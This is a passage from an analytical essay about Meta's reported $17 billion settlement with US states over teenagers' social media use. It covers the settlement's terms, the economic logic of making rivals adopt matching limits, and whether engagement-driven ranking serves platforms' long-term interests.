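An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, which could produce evidence about well-being that outsiders have lacked.

The $17 billion payment is small relative to Meta's revenue. Spread over ten years, it is $1.7 billion a year, or 0.8% of the 2025 revenue of $201 billion reported in Gulf News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). But Meta might have lost far more in court. *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites projections of more than $1 trillion in claims, against a market value of about $1.5 trillion. Even a 2% chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $20 billion, more than the settlement.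 James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the decision to settle proved that the prospect of paying real money works.

It is less clear whether the changes will help teenagers much. If average Instagram use is close to the 46 minutes in Meta's documents, a two-hour limit affects only heavy users. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and the first witness at the trial, told PBS that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He compared the limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day, and wanted Meta to change what it recommends to teenagers. About two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to go further, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

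A court can make a company change when the company has no reason to do so itself, but the court can also choose a bad remedy. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, argues that settlements let states obtain restrictions that the First Amendment would bar them from imposing by law, and that the users affected, including children, have no chance to challenge those restrictions. She says the terms may or may not make children safer, but they seriously harm free expression, privacy and competition.

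### Why Meta wanted its rivals included

The states will receive about 30% of Meta's payment only if YouTube and TikTok both adopt similar limits and make matching payments. If they do, Meta's own limits will also tighten to one hour a day on each app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) told investors that its commitment to the time limit and night block starts at five years and would then grow to ten. Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors.

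Meta's explanation is that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". A hypothetical example shows why that would matter. Two apps each earn 100 if neither limits teenagers' use, and 90 if both do. If only one does, it earns 70 and its rival earns 115. Lawsuits then cost any app without limits 20. Each app still earns more without limits, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both had limits than if neither did.

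| | Rival limits use | Rival doesn't limit use |
|---|---|---|
| This app limits use | 90 | 70 |
| This app doesn't limit use | 95 | 80 |

Each app now earns 90 if both limit use and 80 if neither does. But an app still earns more without limits, whatever its rival does. Legal pressure has therefore given both companies a reason to want a common rule, but not to act alone. If the lawsuits cost 30 instead of 20, each app would prefer to limit use when its rival did. If they cost more than 30, it would limit use whatever its rival did.

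The size of the effect depends on how many teenagers switch. When Goodman and colleagues paid people to use Instagram less, under a third of the time saved went to YouTube and TikTok. Meta's claim is therefore probably exaggerated, although teenagers may switch more than the people in that study.

TikTok has since settled with Alabama alone. Keller reports that TikTok will pay $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle, and that its promised product changes are weaker than Meta's.

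### Whether long-term health is good business

Many people who work on ranking think the critics misunderstand what platform companies want. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, argue in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that companies that want their platforms to last have to care about more than engagement, including whether people's connections on them are healthy and enjoyable. They point out that Instagram doesn't recommend sensational or misleading posts, however much engagement those posts attract.

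On this view, a platform that exploits its users is making a business mistake, and a company that plans to exist in ten years will eventually fix it. The best evidence for this view is what companies do without pressure from a court. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms give quality measures substantial weight in ranking, which implies that they give up some engagement, at least in the short run. Workshop participants generally believed that many of these measures significantly increase long-term retention. Facebook's clickbait penalties and its notification test support this belief.

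Zuckerberg's testimony contains the weak point in this argument. People may well do something more if it is valuable, but they may also do it more out of habit or fear of missing out. A company that treats rising use as proof of value will count those as success too.

Critics accept that protecting long-term user value is good business where dissatisfied users can easily leave, as they can from Bing, but they argue that leaving is often hard. Google's 2020 study suggests that a dominant search engine could get worse without losing revenue, and research on habit and social pressure suggests that many people keep using apps they would rather use less or not at all. In such cases, even a company that planned for the long run and had perfect information would have no commercial reason to change.

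Making it easy for users to leave doesn't always help, though. Users may leave because of a harm they dislike, but also because of a remedy they dislike at first, such as a time limit or a duller feed. When Facebook demoted divisive posts, some users opened the app less often. More competition would make Facebook more responsive to those users, and so less willing to demote the posts.
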